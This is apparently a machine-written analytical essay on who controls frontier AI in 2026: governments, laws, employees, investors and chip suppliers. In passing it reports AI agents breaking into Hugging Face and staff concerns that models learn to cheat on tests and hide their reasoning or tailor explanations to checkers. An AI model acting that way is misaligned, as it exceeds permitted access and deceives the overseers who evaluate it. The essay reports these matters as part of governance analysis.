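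Congress, by contrast, was moving to tighten chip controls. By 4 December, its leaders had agreed to add three chip bills to the defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century (Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). The AI Overwatch Act would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, the Chip Security Act would require chips to report their location, and the Match Act would press allies to stop servicing Chinese chip-making machines. If the bills pass, a future president could no longer bargain away the controls without Congress.

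The reversals show that Nvidia could influence the people who decide, at least until the scandal. They are often taken as proof that Nvidia controls the government, but the company still had to ask those people for a decision.

### Laws in Europe and the American states

The European Union has the broadest legal powers over frontier models. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them, and developers of the most capable ones to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order changes, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

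Governments may act too slowly to control AI. Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, the Commission opened its first cases against Apple and Meta in March 2024 and fined them 13 months later. AI companies release several generations of models in that time. Regulators can act faster. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks. But withdrawing a model from Europe does not stop its developer from training new ones in the United States.

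California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety plan, report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and protect employees who raise concerns. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, while Anthropic raised $81 billion in its share listing. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois bans AI systems from providing therapy and bans employers from using AI in ways that discriminate. These laws make it easier to find out what companies are doing, but they would do little to stop a company that was willing to pay the fines.

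Washington has tried to stop the states from going further. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year freeze on state AI laws in July 2025, but that December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws he considered onerous (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). Two months later, Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah, proposed a bill much like California's law. The White House wrote to the majority leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent, but died in the state Senate. Fiefia then beat a sitting senator in a primary by more than two to one, and plans to reintroduce the bill.

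Governments can therefore block each other's use of power. Bachrach and Baratz would have recognised the Utah letter as a way to keep an issue from reaching a vote, though in this case the people doing so were in government themselves.

### China's hold over its companies

China's government has more ways to intervene, and courts restrain it less. In 2020, regulators halted the share listing of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to start, after its founder Jack Ma had criticised them. State investors have board seats at subsidiaries of companies such as ByteDance through small stakes they hold in those subsidiaries. Since August 2023, companies offering the public AI services that can influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their models with the internet regulator. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had registered.

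Chinese officials also influence what companies buy and where their staff go. *The Information* reported in March 2025 that DeepSeek's employees faced travel restrictions and that some had handed over their passports. That September, according to the *Financial Times*, China's internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying one of the chips Nvidia made for China. American companies have not faced a comparable combination of pressures.

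Even so, the state cannot make a technology work by ordering companies to use it. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from Huawei, China's leading chip designer. The training kept failing, and the company went back to Nvidia's chips. The registration rule also leaves a gap, because it applies only to services offered to the public in China. A company can train and use a powerful model internally without registering it. American practice has a similar gap, since the government has intervened mainly at release or sale.

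Neither the United States nor China can directly restrain the other's companies. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for the two governments to warn each other about AI incidents, Axios reported, and a regular dialogue about AI, which Beijing calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The channel could prevent one side from mistaking a runaway AI agent for an attack, but neither the channel nor the dialogue limits what anyone may build.

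### The White House accord and what followed

If governments have the final say, they should have used it after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the heads of the leading laboratories began asking for rules. The American government's main response was the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire outside auditors, and have a committee of independent directors review the results.

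The AI Responsibility Accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026). An executive order issued the same day as the accord directed officials to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". An order in June had already set up voluntary government checks of frontier models before release (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

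On 2 December, VandeHei and Allen reported no new laws and no real enforcement in the 11 weeks since Amodei's first essay. The next day, officials met the companies and set some dates. The companies are to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Their board committees "will aim to" meet by the same January date (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). These dates make the accord easier to check, but the accord still has no penalty for a company that misses them.

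Other parts of the government have done more. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, is investigating several AI companies and is expected to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. A new interagency group, the Super Intelligence Force, is considering how existing liability law applies to AI and should report around the start of February 2027.

Bills in Congress would also give the government more power over AI. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July by a Republican and a Democrat, would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Unlike most existing government powers, this one would apply to work inside a laboratory. Another bill would require companies to be able to shut their systems down, and a third would pause advanced AI development until Congress had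 created an agency to oversee it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says the scope and timing of any new law are uncertain.

The elections of November 2026 improved these bills' chances. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, and in one exit poll 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice. But if Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

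### Lobbying and regulatory capture

AI companies and their investors spend heavily to influence these decisions. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised about $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that backs candidates who want more regulation. Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025. Senator Jim Banks, who wrote the Gain AI Act, told Huang at a hearing in December that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the act.

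The results have been mixed. Nvidia won in 2025 but is losing in 2026. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby group that wants one national standard, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier AI law, won a seat in Congress. Nobody knows how much stricter the rules would be without the money, which may have had its greatest effect on bills that never got a hearing.

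Critics also suspect that the laboratory leaders' own proposals for regulation would protect their companies from competition. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets the rules to serve itself at the public's expense. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of audits and assessments, but the many firms that make small custom models cannot. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting companies use safety fears to build a "moat" against competitors. Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and alter them.

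The cost argument is weak against the bills that are furthest along. The FRONTIER Act covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which excludes almost every start-up, and California reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Sacks has a better case against limits on the speed of progress. If no company may improve its models quickly, whichever one leads when the rule starts will probably stay ahead, and Anthropic is among the leaders. That is a reason to let someone other than the leading companies write the limits, but it doesn't show that limits are unnecessary.

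### Nationalisation

A government that wanted more than influence could take over the companies. In 2017, Brockman imagined OpenAI becoming a government project. In 2024, Aschenbrenner predicted that the American government would start such a project by 2027 or 2028, because no start-up could be trusted to guard superintelligence from foreign spies. In November that year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to develop AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. The government has since shown some willingness to own companies, agreeing in August 2025 to take about 10 per cent of the chip maker Intel.

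The law would make it hard for a government to take over an AI laboratory. When President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress. A government could take a laboratory's buildings, computers and models in a day, but it could not compel the researchers to stay, and most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave when the board dismissed Sam Altman. Government ownership would not necessarily slow AI development, since Aschenbrenner and the commission both wanted to beat China. It would also give great power to whoever led the government.

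A power to suspend a dangerous model would achieve much of the safety goal at far less cost, if officials knew when to use it.

### How governments could lose the power to stop

Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. In *The Closing Window* (2026), he asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI if they later decide they must. He describes four groups of developments, 15 in all, that could prevent governments from doing so, and judges how hard each development would be to undo.

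| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips | | Chips already sold spread too widely; too many factories make new ones | Someone defeats the monitoring of chips |
| Limits on training | More efficient algorithms; new kinds of AI | Training spread over many small sites; failure to restrict research | |
| Dangerous models | Someone builds one; someone releases one; someone releases one that can run by itself | | |
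| Politics | | Society comes to depend on AI; geopolitical changes | Companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; nobody enforces the rules |

The table depends on Barnett's assumption that governments would ban training above a set amount of computing, gather large groups of chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that would undermine the limit, and check on each other. He concentrates on training because it is much easier to detect than running a model. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

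Better algorithms weaken such a limit every year. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today. If the need keeps falling by a factor of 3 each year, 1,000 chips could train it in the same time after about four years. At a factor of 60, that would happen in little more than one year. Governments would then have to find and watch far smaller groups of chips, but the estimates vary too widely to show how urgent the problem is.

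Barnett thinks it is largely too late to act once someone has trained a dangerous model. The model is a set of files that fits on an ordinary hard disk, training leaves many copies, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that all of them are gone. He also warns that governments may pass a point of no return without noticing, so he recommends acting early. This is a harsher version of Collingridge's dilemma, because some later corrections would be impossible.

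Barnett defines a dangerous model very broadly, as any model that could substantially help to build a catastrophic one, or that someone could modify to do so. His plan lets people keep using existing models because he assumes they are not dangerous in this sense. That assumption may already be out of date, since Anthropic and OpenAI now say their models do a growing share of AI research. Governments that would settle for less certainty have more options. Barnett accepts that liability laws and mandatory reports, the measures legislators have mostly proposed, may not need comprehensive monitoring of chips.

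Several of his recommendations are close to what Congress is considering. He wants new chips to report their location, as the Chip Security Act would require, and wants chip-making to stay in few hands. But export controls could work against the second aim. Huang argues that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected market to grow in. He has a strong commercial interest in saying so, but if he is right, the controls preserve American power over AI chips for some years while speeding up the arrival of a supplier that Washington can't control.

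### Unused power and absent power

Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, thinks writers on AI governance too often discuss what "we" should do without asking who would do it. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) reviews a 600-page book on global AI governance that uses "we" more than 400 times. He argues that states still have formidable power over markets, infrastructure and companies, but that a few private companies make the main decisions about frontier AI and have the expertise and infrastructure that effective rules depend on. Those entitled to decide for the public now often lack the knowledge and technical means to do so, while the companies that have them answer to shareholders.

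The mismatch sometimes arises because governments don't use a power they have, and sometimes because they lack the power. The American government's failure to regulate frontier training is mostly the first kind. Congress could pass the FRONTIER Act, and the speed of the Fable 5 order suggests that companies would obey. But no government can recall a model whose files thousands of people have downloaded, or prove that a rival has deleted one. A country with no frontier companies and few chips may be able to do little more than keep a service out of its own market. Barnett's main point is that governments can also lose powers they have not used.

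Governments meet only part of Rosenbacke and colleagues' definition of control. The American government and the EU can challenge companies, and the American government has stopped a release and blocked sales, but none of the interventions of 2022 to 2026 described here halted a training run. Governments are worse at detection, because officials rely heavily on what companies tell them. OpenAI itself took from May to July 2026 to understand what its agents were doing, and a law that requires a report within 15 days cannot help while the company doesn't know it has anything to report. Embedded evaluators and government testing could improve detection, but both currently depend largely on the companies' consent.

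Chesterman also argues that governments seldom build major international institutions without a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War, and the International Atomic Energy Agency followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He acknowledges that governments sometimes act sooner, as they did over the ozone layer. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody and led to a voluntary accord. A worse incident might persuade governments to use the powers they have neglected. But those powers might no longer be enough if the incident involved a model that had already spread.

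## The case that control lies with researchers, investors and chip makers

Although a president can order an AI model off the market and a chief executive can order one built, nobody can build one without researchers, money and chips. Some people therefore think that control of AI lies with whoever can withhold them.

The sociologist Richard Emerson gave the basic argument in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). He treated power as a feature of a relationship, not of a person, and set the power of A over B equal to B's dependence on A:

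P(A over B) = D(B on A)

People depend more on a supplier the more they want what it provides, and less the more easily they can get it elsewhere. A village with only one well depends on the well's owner. If somebody digs a second well, the first owner loses most of his power, although his well holds as much water as before.

Emerson added that the weaker party can reduce the imbalance in four ways. It can want what the stronger party offers less, find another source, give the stronger party a reason to need it in return, or band together with others in the same position. Google gained another source of AI chips by designing its own, and employees band together when they sign a joint letter.

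A supplier's power over an AI laboratory therefore depends on how few others supply the same input, how easily the laboratory could replace the supplier, and whether suppliers can act together. For example, a laboratory may be able to replace any one of a thousand researchers, but it would find it very hard to replace them all if they left on the same day.

### Scarce people

A venture capitalist makes the case for researchers in Brookings' *Researchers United?*, written early in 2025. An experienced AI engineer had told the investor that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. It takes years to train more, so a laboratory that loses its best people may not recover. Some of them earned $5 million or more a year. (A few months later, Meta was reportedly offering a handful of researchers more than $100 million each.)

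The investor thinks AI company employees barely use their power. They see problems before their bosses, they know which remedies might work, and they can act faster than a legislature. They could demand a board seat or a works council, which is a body of elected employees that managers must consult. But the investor concedes that perhaps no single employee can stop a release, that leaders control the budgets, and that people with similar ideas replace those who resign.

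The figure of 100 was one person's guess, and the knowledge has spread since. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, the research institute Epoch AI estimates that the best freely downloadable models are about four months behind the best closed ones, so many people outside the leading laboratories must know how to build models close to the frontier. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees in September 2026.

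Brookings also published the claim that staff have less reason than executives to maximise the value of the company's shares. *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026) reports that the company's November listing made thousands of its employees millionaires on paper, which makes that claim less convincing. The OpenAI staff who threatened to resign in 2023 were hard to replace and acted together, but they used their power to bring back their chief executive, not to change what he was building.

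### Staff protests since 2018

In 2017, Google began helping the US Department of Defense with Project Maven, which used AI to identify people and vehicles in drone footage. In the spring of 2018, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter telling their chief executive that Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The employees won by Dahl's standard, because managers had wanted the work. Google kept its promise on weapons in place until February 2025, but the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir.

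Google's staff had less leverage when they protested again. In April 2024, the company dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government. It had been cutting thousands of jobs for more than a year, so it had less reason to fear losing more staff.

Two months later, a group that included nine current and former OpenAI employees published a letter calling for better protection for whistleblowers. They accused the company of making departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance* (2024), several current employees endorsed the letter anonymously for fear of retaliation. Their anonymity shows how hard it is for employees to organise when an employer can punish them one at a time. OpenAI had already begun releasing people from the agreements after a press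 report. California's law on frontier AI now protects employees who raise concerns. The letter probably helped make whistleblower protection a respectable subject, though legislators had other reasons to act.

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of rival AI companies published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller firms (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). Willison (2026) counted 1,324 names by 2 August. The signers asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI research. They wanted the tools ready in case a slowdown became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind,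 OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), but did not ask for a slowdown.

Amodei signed the statement, as did his co-founder Jack Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies then endorsed it, according to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Its main request was to Washington, not to the signers' employers. The statement therefore doesn't show employees overruling their leaders, because Dahl's test needs a disagreement in which one side gives way.

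The statement did help give the debate a vocabulary. By the end of July, Altman had said on a podcast that the industry might "have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In early September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the laboratories to agree immediately on a framework for pacing, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Amodei used the phrase in the title of his essay a week later. The American government responded to the summer's events with a voluntary accord and a dialogue with Beijing, which together fall well short of what the signers described.

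Jacob Coxon, by contrast, acted alone. He was 27 and had spent three years on pre-training, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September he resigned, writing that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He urged other researchers to demand different conditions, and suggested agreements between rival laboratories or a temporary ban on some kinds of progress, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science research, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet.

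Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports that Coxon acknowledged his resignation would not slow the race by itself. It did get people's attention. Amodei's first essay appeared four days later, and Alberto thinks the resignation had made the public more willing to listen to it, though Amodei gave reasons other than the resignation for writing. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon was outside its headquarters calling for a ban on AI that improves itself. Investors paid well above the offer price for the shares that day.

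Five days after the listing, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies' most powerful unreleased models could not be released safely. Axios had spoken to more than two dozen people, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. They worried that rewarding a model for passing tests during training can teach it to cheat, and that the best models increasingly hide their reasoning or give explanations designed to satisfy the people checking them. Some staff wanted to keep new models inside the company, some wanted to stop training them, and others thought the problems could be fixed.

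Amodei announced a delay to Anthropic's next training run six days after the report. The report can't have caused the delay, because the company had told investors about one in October. Employees may have pressed for it earlier in private meetings, and they could have more influence that way than in public. But neither company has permanently stopped training new models, and employees who disagree about whether to stop will find it hard to threaten a walkout.

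By Rosenbacke and colleagues' definition of control, employees are much better at detecting and challenging problems than at stopping them. Sharma and Monalisa object that the public shouldn't have to rely on employees to speak out when something is going wrong. They are right, but until outside evaluators have the same access as staff, employees will often be the only people who know about a problem and are willing to disclose it. Their power to refuse work may shrink as AI does more of it.

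### Physicists and biologists

Scientists have tried before to control what they were making. In 1939, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing research that might help Germany build an atomic bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. From 1940, physicists in the United States withheld their papers, but a Soviet physicist, Georgy Flerov, noticed that the Americans had stopped publishing. In 1942, he wrote to Stalin urging him to start work on a bomb.

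By 1945, Szilard was working in Chicago for the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb. In June, a committee there led by James Franck, a German-born Nobel laureate, warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race. The Franck Report proposed demonstrating the bomb first in a desert or on a barren island. Five days later, a panel of four senior physicists that included Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi told the government it saw no acceptable alternative to military use. In July, Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition to President Truman, who probably never saw it. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, had already left the project after learning that Germany was no longer trying to build a bomb, but the work continued.

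The physicists were most powerful in 1939, when the knowledge was in their heads and nobody had built anything. By the summer of 1945, the government had the factories, the designs and the first bombs, and no longer needed the physicists' consent. They regained some influence after the war, when they helped defeat a bill that would have given the armed forces a large role in atomic energy. Congress put a civilian commission in charge instead.

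Biologists did better thirty years later. In the early 1970s, they learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some worried about what the new bacteria might do if they escaped. Paul Berg of Stanford University had already postponed one of his own experiments with a virus that causes tumours in animals. In July 1974, he and ten colleagues publicly asked biologists everywhere to postpone certain kinds of experiment. As far as anyone knows, they all did. In February 1975, about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The next year, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this into rules for everyone it funded. It later relaxed the rules as the feared accidents did not happen.

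| | Atomic bomb, 1945 | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the scientists spoke up | After the government had built the factories | When few laboratories used the technique | After companies had committed hundreds of billions of dollars |
| What they wanted | No surprise attack with a finished weapon | A short delay to a few kinds of experiment | Tools for slowing down; for some, an end to training |
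| Who paid for the work | The army | Mostly public agencies | Private companies and their investors |
| Who might not wait | Japan was still fighting, and the Soviet Union might build a bomb | Other biologists, nearly all of whom agreed to wait | Rival companies, and China |

At Asilomar, the people who wanted a delay would also have to observe it. They gave up a few months of work, and an agency that could withdraw their grants enforced the agreement. Companies had not yet made money from genetic engineering. Even so, the rules had no force in the Soviet Union, which was starting a secret programme to use the technique for weapons.

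The heads of AI laboratories say they agree with their researchers, an advantage Szilard lacked. In most other respects, the researchers' situation is closer to his than to Berg's. They could imitate Berg most easily by starting with a refusal to do a few dangerous kinds of experiment, such as letting a model train its successor without supervision. This would require them to give up much less than ending all training would, so more people might join.

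### Investors

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, 77 per cent more than in 2025, according to figures the *Financial Times* compiled in the spring. Several of these companies also own parts of the laboratories they supply. Microsoft has a stake in OpenAI, and Google owned about 14 per cent of Anthropic in early 2025, according to court papers. When Anthropic listed its shares, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC together bought another $26 billion worth in a private sale.

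These stakes give investors less control than their size suggests. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* explains that Google and Amazon hold Anthropic shares with no votes. The seven founders jointly hold one special share that always carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters. They can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust only together with employees, who get votes on special matters largely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity.

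Investors have the most influence over companies that need their money. By June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had about $131 billion of it, so no single shareholder could have forced it to do anything by withholding money. OpenAI was in a weaker position in March 2025, when it announced a funding round of up to $40 billion led by SoftBank, a Japanese investment company. The amount could fall to $20 billion unless OpenAI restructured by the end of the year, and it finished restructuring that October. This is the clearest recent case of investors steering a laboratory, but what they influenced was its legal structure, and nothing public suggests that they chose its models or safeguards.

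Anthropic's contracts for computing may constrain it more than its shareholders do. By the end of September 2026, it had committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all on computing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Some of these agreements are conditional or easy to cancel. For example, either side can end the contract with SpaceX's AI subsidiary, worth up to $120.5 billion, with 90 days' notice once an initial period ends in early 2027. Under other agreements, Anthropic must pay Google at least $114.5 billion, Amazon at least $110 billion and Microsoft at least $44.9 billion, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026). Anthropic largely owes this money even if it doesn't use the computers. Yeni Şafak puts the total that Anthropic must pay regardless of business conditions at $417 billion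 or more, which is about six years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026.

These are also among the longest industry plans that outsiders can read. Some run for up to ten years, and a company that abandons one still has to pay. They commit Anthropic to buying a great deal of computing power but leave it free to decide what to run on it.

They do make a long delay expensive, because Anthropic's income is much less certain than its costs. About 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay for what they use. In one recent quarter, more than 80 per cent came from models less than six months old. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic told investors it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. Anthropic also warned them that its safety measures could slow its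 progress compared with rivals that take fewer precautions. Companies list a wide range of risks in a prospectus because warning shareholders helps protect them from lawsuits. But if Anthropic went a year without a new model and customers left, it would still owe most of its costs.

A short delay is different because Anthropic can use the computers for its customers or for safety research in the meantime. Its shares rose on the day it announced the six-week delay. Shareholders have mostly rewarded growth. They may tolerate caution that doesn't threaten growth, but nobody has yet tested what they would do if it did.

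### Machines, factories, memory and processors

Chip supply is far more concentrated than research talent or money. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints circuits on silicon using light of a very short wavelength. ASML is the only company that sells the machines for this, and it delivers about four dozen a year. The German firm Zeiss makes the mirrors that direct the light inside them.

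| Input | Main supplier | Share | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet machines | ASML | 100 per cent | Older machines, which are slower and costlier for advanced chips |
| Contract chip-making | TSMC | About 70 per cent of revenue in 2025 (TrendForce) | Samsung and Intel, which make far fewer advanced chips for others |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix | 62 per cent of shipments in spring 2025 (Counterpoint) | Micron with 21 per cent and Samsung with 17 |
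| AI processors | Nvidia | Over 60 per cent of computing power at the start of 2026 (Epoch AI) | Google's and Amazon's own chips; AMD |

TSMC makes an even larger share of the most advanced chips, around 90 per cent by most estimates. Anthropic told investors that most of the world's capacity for such chips is in Taiwan, and that new factories elsewhere may not reduce the risk much in the foreseeable future. High-bandwidth memory consists of memory chips stacked next to the processor, which would otherwise spend much of its time waiting for data. By the end of 2025, SK Hynix and Micron had both said that they had sold all they could make in 2026.

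These companies rank differently by Emerson's principle than by market value. Nvidia was worth much more than ASML or TSMC in 2025, but its customers can replace it more easily. Anthropic, for example, uses Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's. Nvidia also depends on its customers, two of which provided 39 per cent of its revenue in one quarter of 2025. Google can avoid Nvidia by designing its own chips, but it still needs TSMC to make them. TSMC needs ASML, and ASML needs Zeiss. Even ASML may eventually be replaceable. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, though it had not yet made a working chip.

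Chip suppliers have affected how fast AI develops, mostly through ordinary business caution. The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that Altman had asked TSMC to help build about three dozen new factories, and that its executives thought the idea absurd. A modern chip factory takes years to build and loses money if it stands idle. In January 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said he was "very nervous" about whether demand for AI would last, though the company planned to invest more than $50 billion that year. His decisions limit how many AI chips are available two or three years later, a power most governments don't have. But his concern was financial, and no major chip supplier is publicly known to have refused to supply a laboratory because of its approach to safety.

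Huang's absence from Nvidia in November 2026 was an unplanned test of how much one person in this chain matters. Colette Kress, the finance chief, ran the company until he returned 11 days after resigning. Nvidia said that its customer commitments and product plans would continue without interruption, but investors evidently thought he mattered. Its shares fell more than 14 per cent early on the first day, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026), and finished 8.2 per cent down. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia After Huang* reports that AMD and Broadcom rose.

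There is no sign that any laboratory received fewer chips or changed what it was building. Eleven days is too short to show much, because Nvidia plans its products years ahead and customers order them long in advance. A permanent successor might have lobbied differently over exports, or been less willing to finance the data-centre operators and AI developers that buy Nvidia's chips. Either could have changed who gets computing power, but it is harder to see how either would have changed what the buyers did with it.

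### Land and electricity

A data centre also needs land, electricity and often water, which gives influence to people outside AI. In Ireland, data centres used 22 per cent of the metered electricity in 2024, and the grid operator had by then largely stopped connecting new ones around Dublin. In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large project after residents protested about water and power. A year later, Texas, which had been one of the easiest places in America to build, paused some data-centre development. Opposition to data centres may also have helped the Democrats in the midterm elections.

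Local refusals can stop a data centre because, unlike software, it needs a physical site, but the developer can usually find another one. The developer in Tucson redesigned its project to use less water and pursued it on land outside the city. When the grid in Memphis could not supply enough power quickly in 2024, Musk's xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. Not every developer can do the same, because three companies make most of the world's large turbines, and by 2026 buyers were waiting years for them.

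Neighbours of data centres would have far more power if they acted together, but one town wants lower electricity bills and the next wants the tax revenue. A national limit would overcome this, but Congress would have to pass it. For now, a pause in one state can delay a project or raise its cost, but the residents who win it usually have no opinion on which models the data centre should run.

### Refusing and directing

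A supplier can refuse to sell, or sell less, but the customer still decides how to use whatever it gets. Suppose TSMC's directors came to fear AI and halved their production of AI chips. Prices would rise, and the richest laboratories would outbid universities, small firms and independent safety researchers for the rest. AI would probably advance more slowly. But the directors would have no say in what customers trained on the remaining chips or what safeguards they used, and the companies the directors feared most might end up with a larger share of the chips.

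To direct a customer, a supplier has to attach a condition to the supply, check whether the customer meets it, and be able to afford to stop supplying if the customer doesn't. The NIH could do all of this in 1976. Biologists had to describe their experiments to get a grant, and refusing a grant saved the agency money. SoftBank could read the announcement to check whether OpenAI had restructured. TSMC cannot see what a chip does once it is in a data centre, and it loses a sale whenever it refuses an order. Agreeing with other chip makers to refuse together might also break competition law. Employees can see what their company is doing, but they give up their pay and often their influence when they leave.

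Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, thinks this understates what the owners of infrastructure can do. She argues in *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI* that a handful of firms have set AI's direction for over a decade. They control the computers, data and labour, and increasingly define what counts as progress and what work researchers can build a career on. The firms don't need to reject other projects, because researchers choose the large-scale ones that the firms can support. This resembles Lukes's account of power over what people want, and is as hard to test. Scaling also won support because it worked, including at OpenAI when it was still a small laboratory short of money.

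Suppliers can shape a technology without trying to. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that research ideas often succeed because they suit the available machines, not because they are better. Neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI models, had existed for decades when researchers found around 2010 that graphics processors could train them many times faster than ordinary chips. Nvidia had developed those processors mainly for video games.

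## The case that competition leaves no one in control

Nobody at Nvidia set out to make neural networks the dominant kind of AI. Some people think the whole field develops like this, without anyone directing it. They argue that technology follows a path of its own, that competitors push each other to go faster than any of them wants, or that decisions are passing from people to AI systems. If any of these arguments is right, no executive, official or supplier is in charge of where AI goes.

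### Inventions with several inventors

Technological determinism is the view that technology shapes society more than society shapes technology. In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the economist Robert Heilbroner argued that technologies arrive in a rough order because each one needs earlier ones. No society could have had nuclear power before it learnt to use electricity. But he thought technology had the most power over people in one period, when markets had freed invention and the institutions that might guide it were still weak. By that reasoning, stronger institutions would give people more control over technology.

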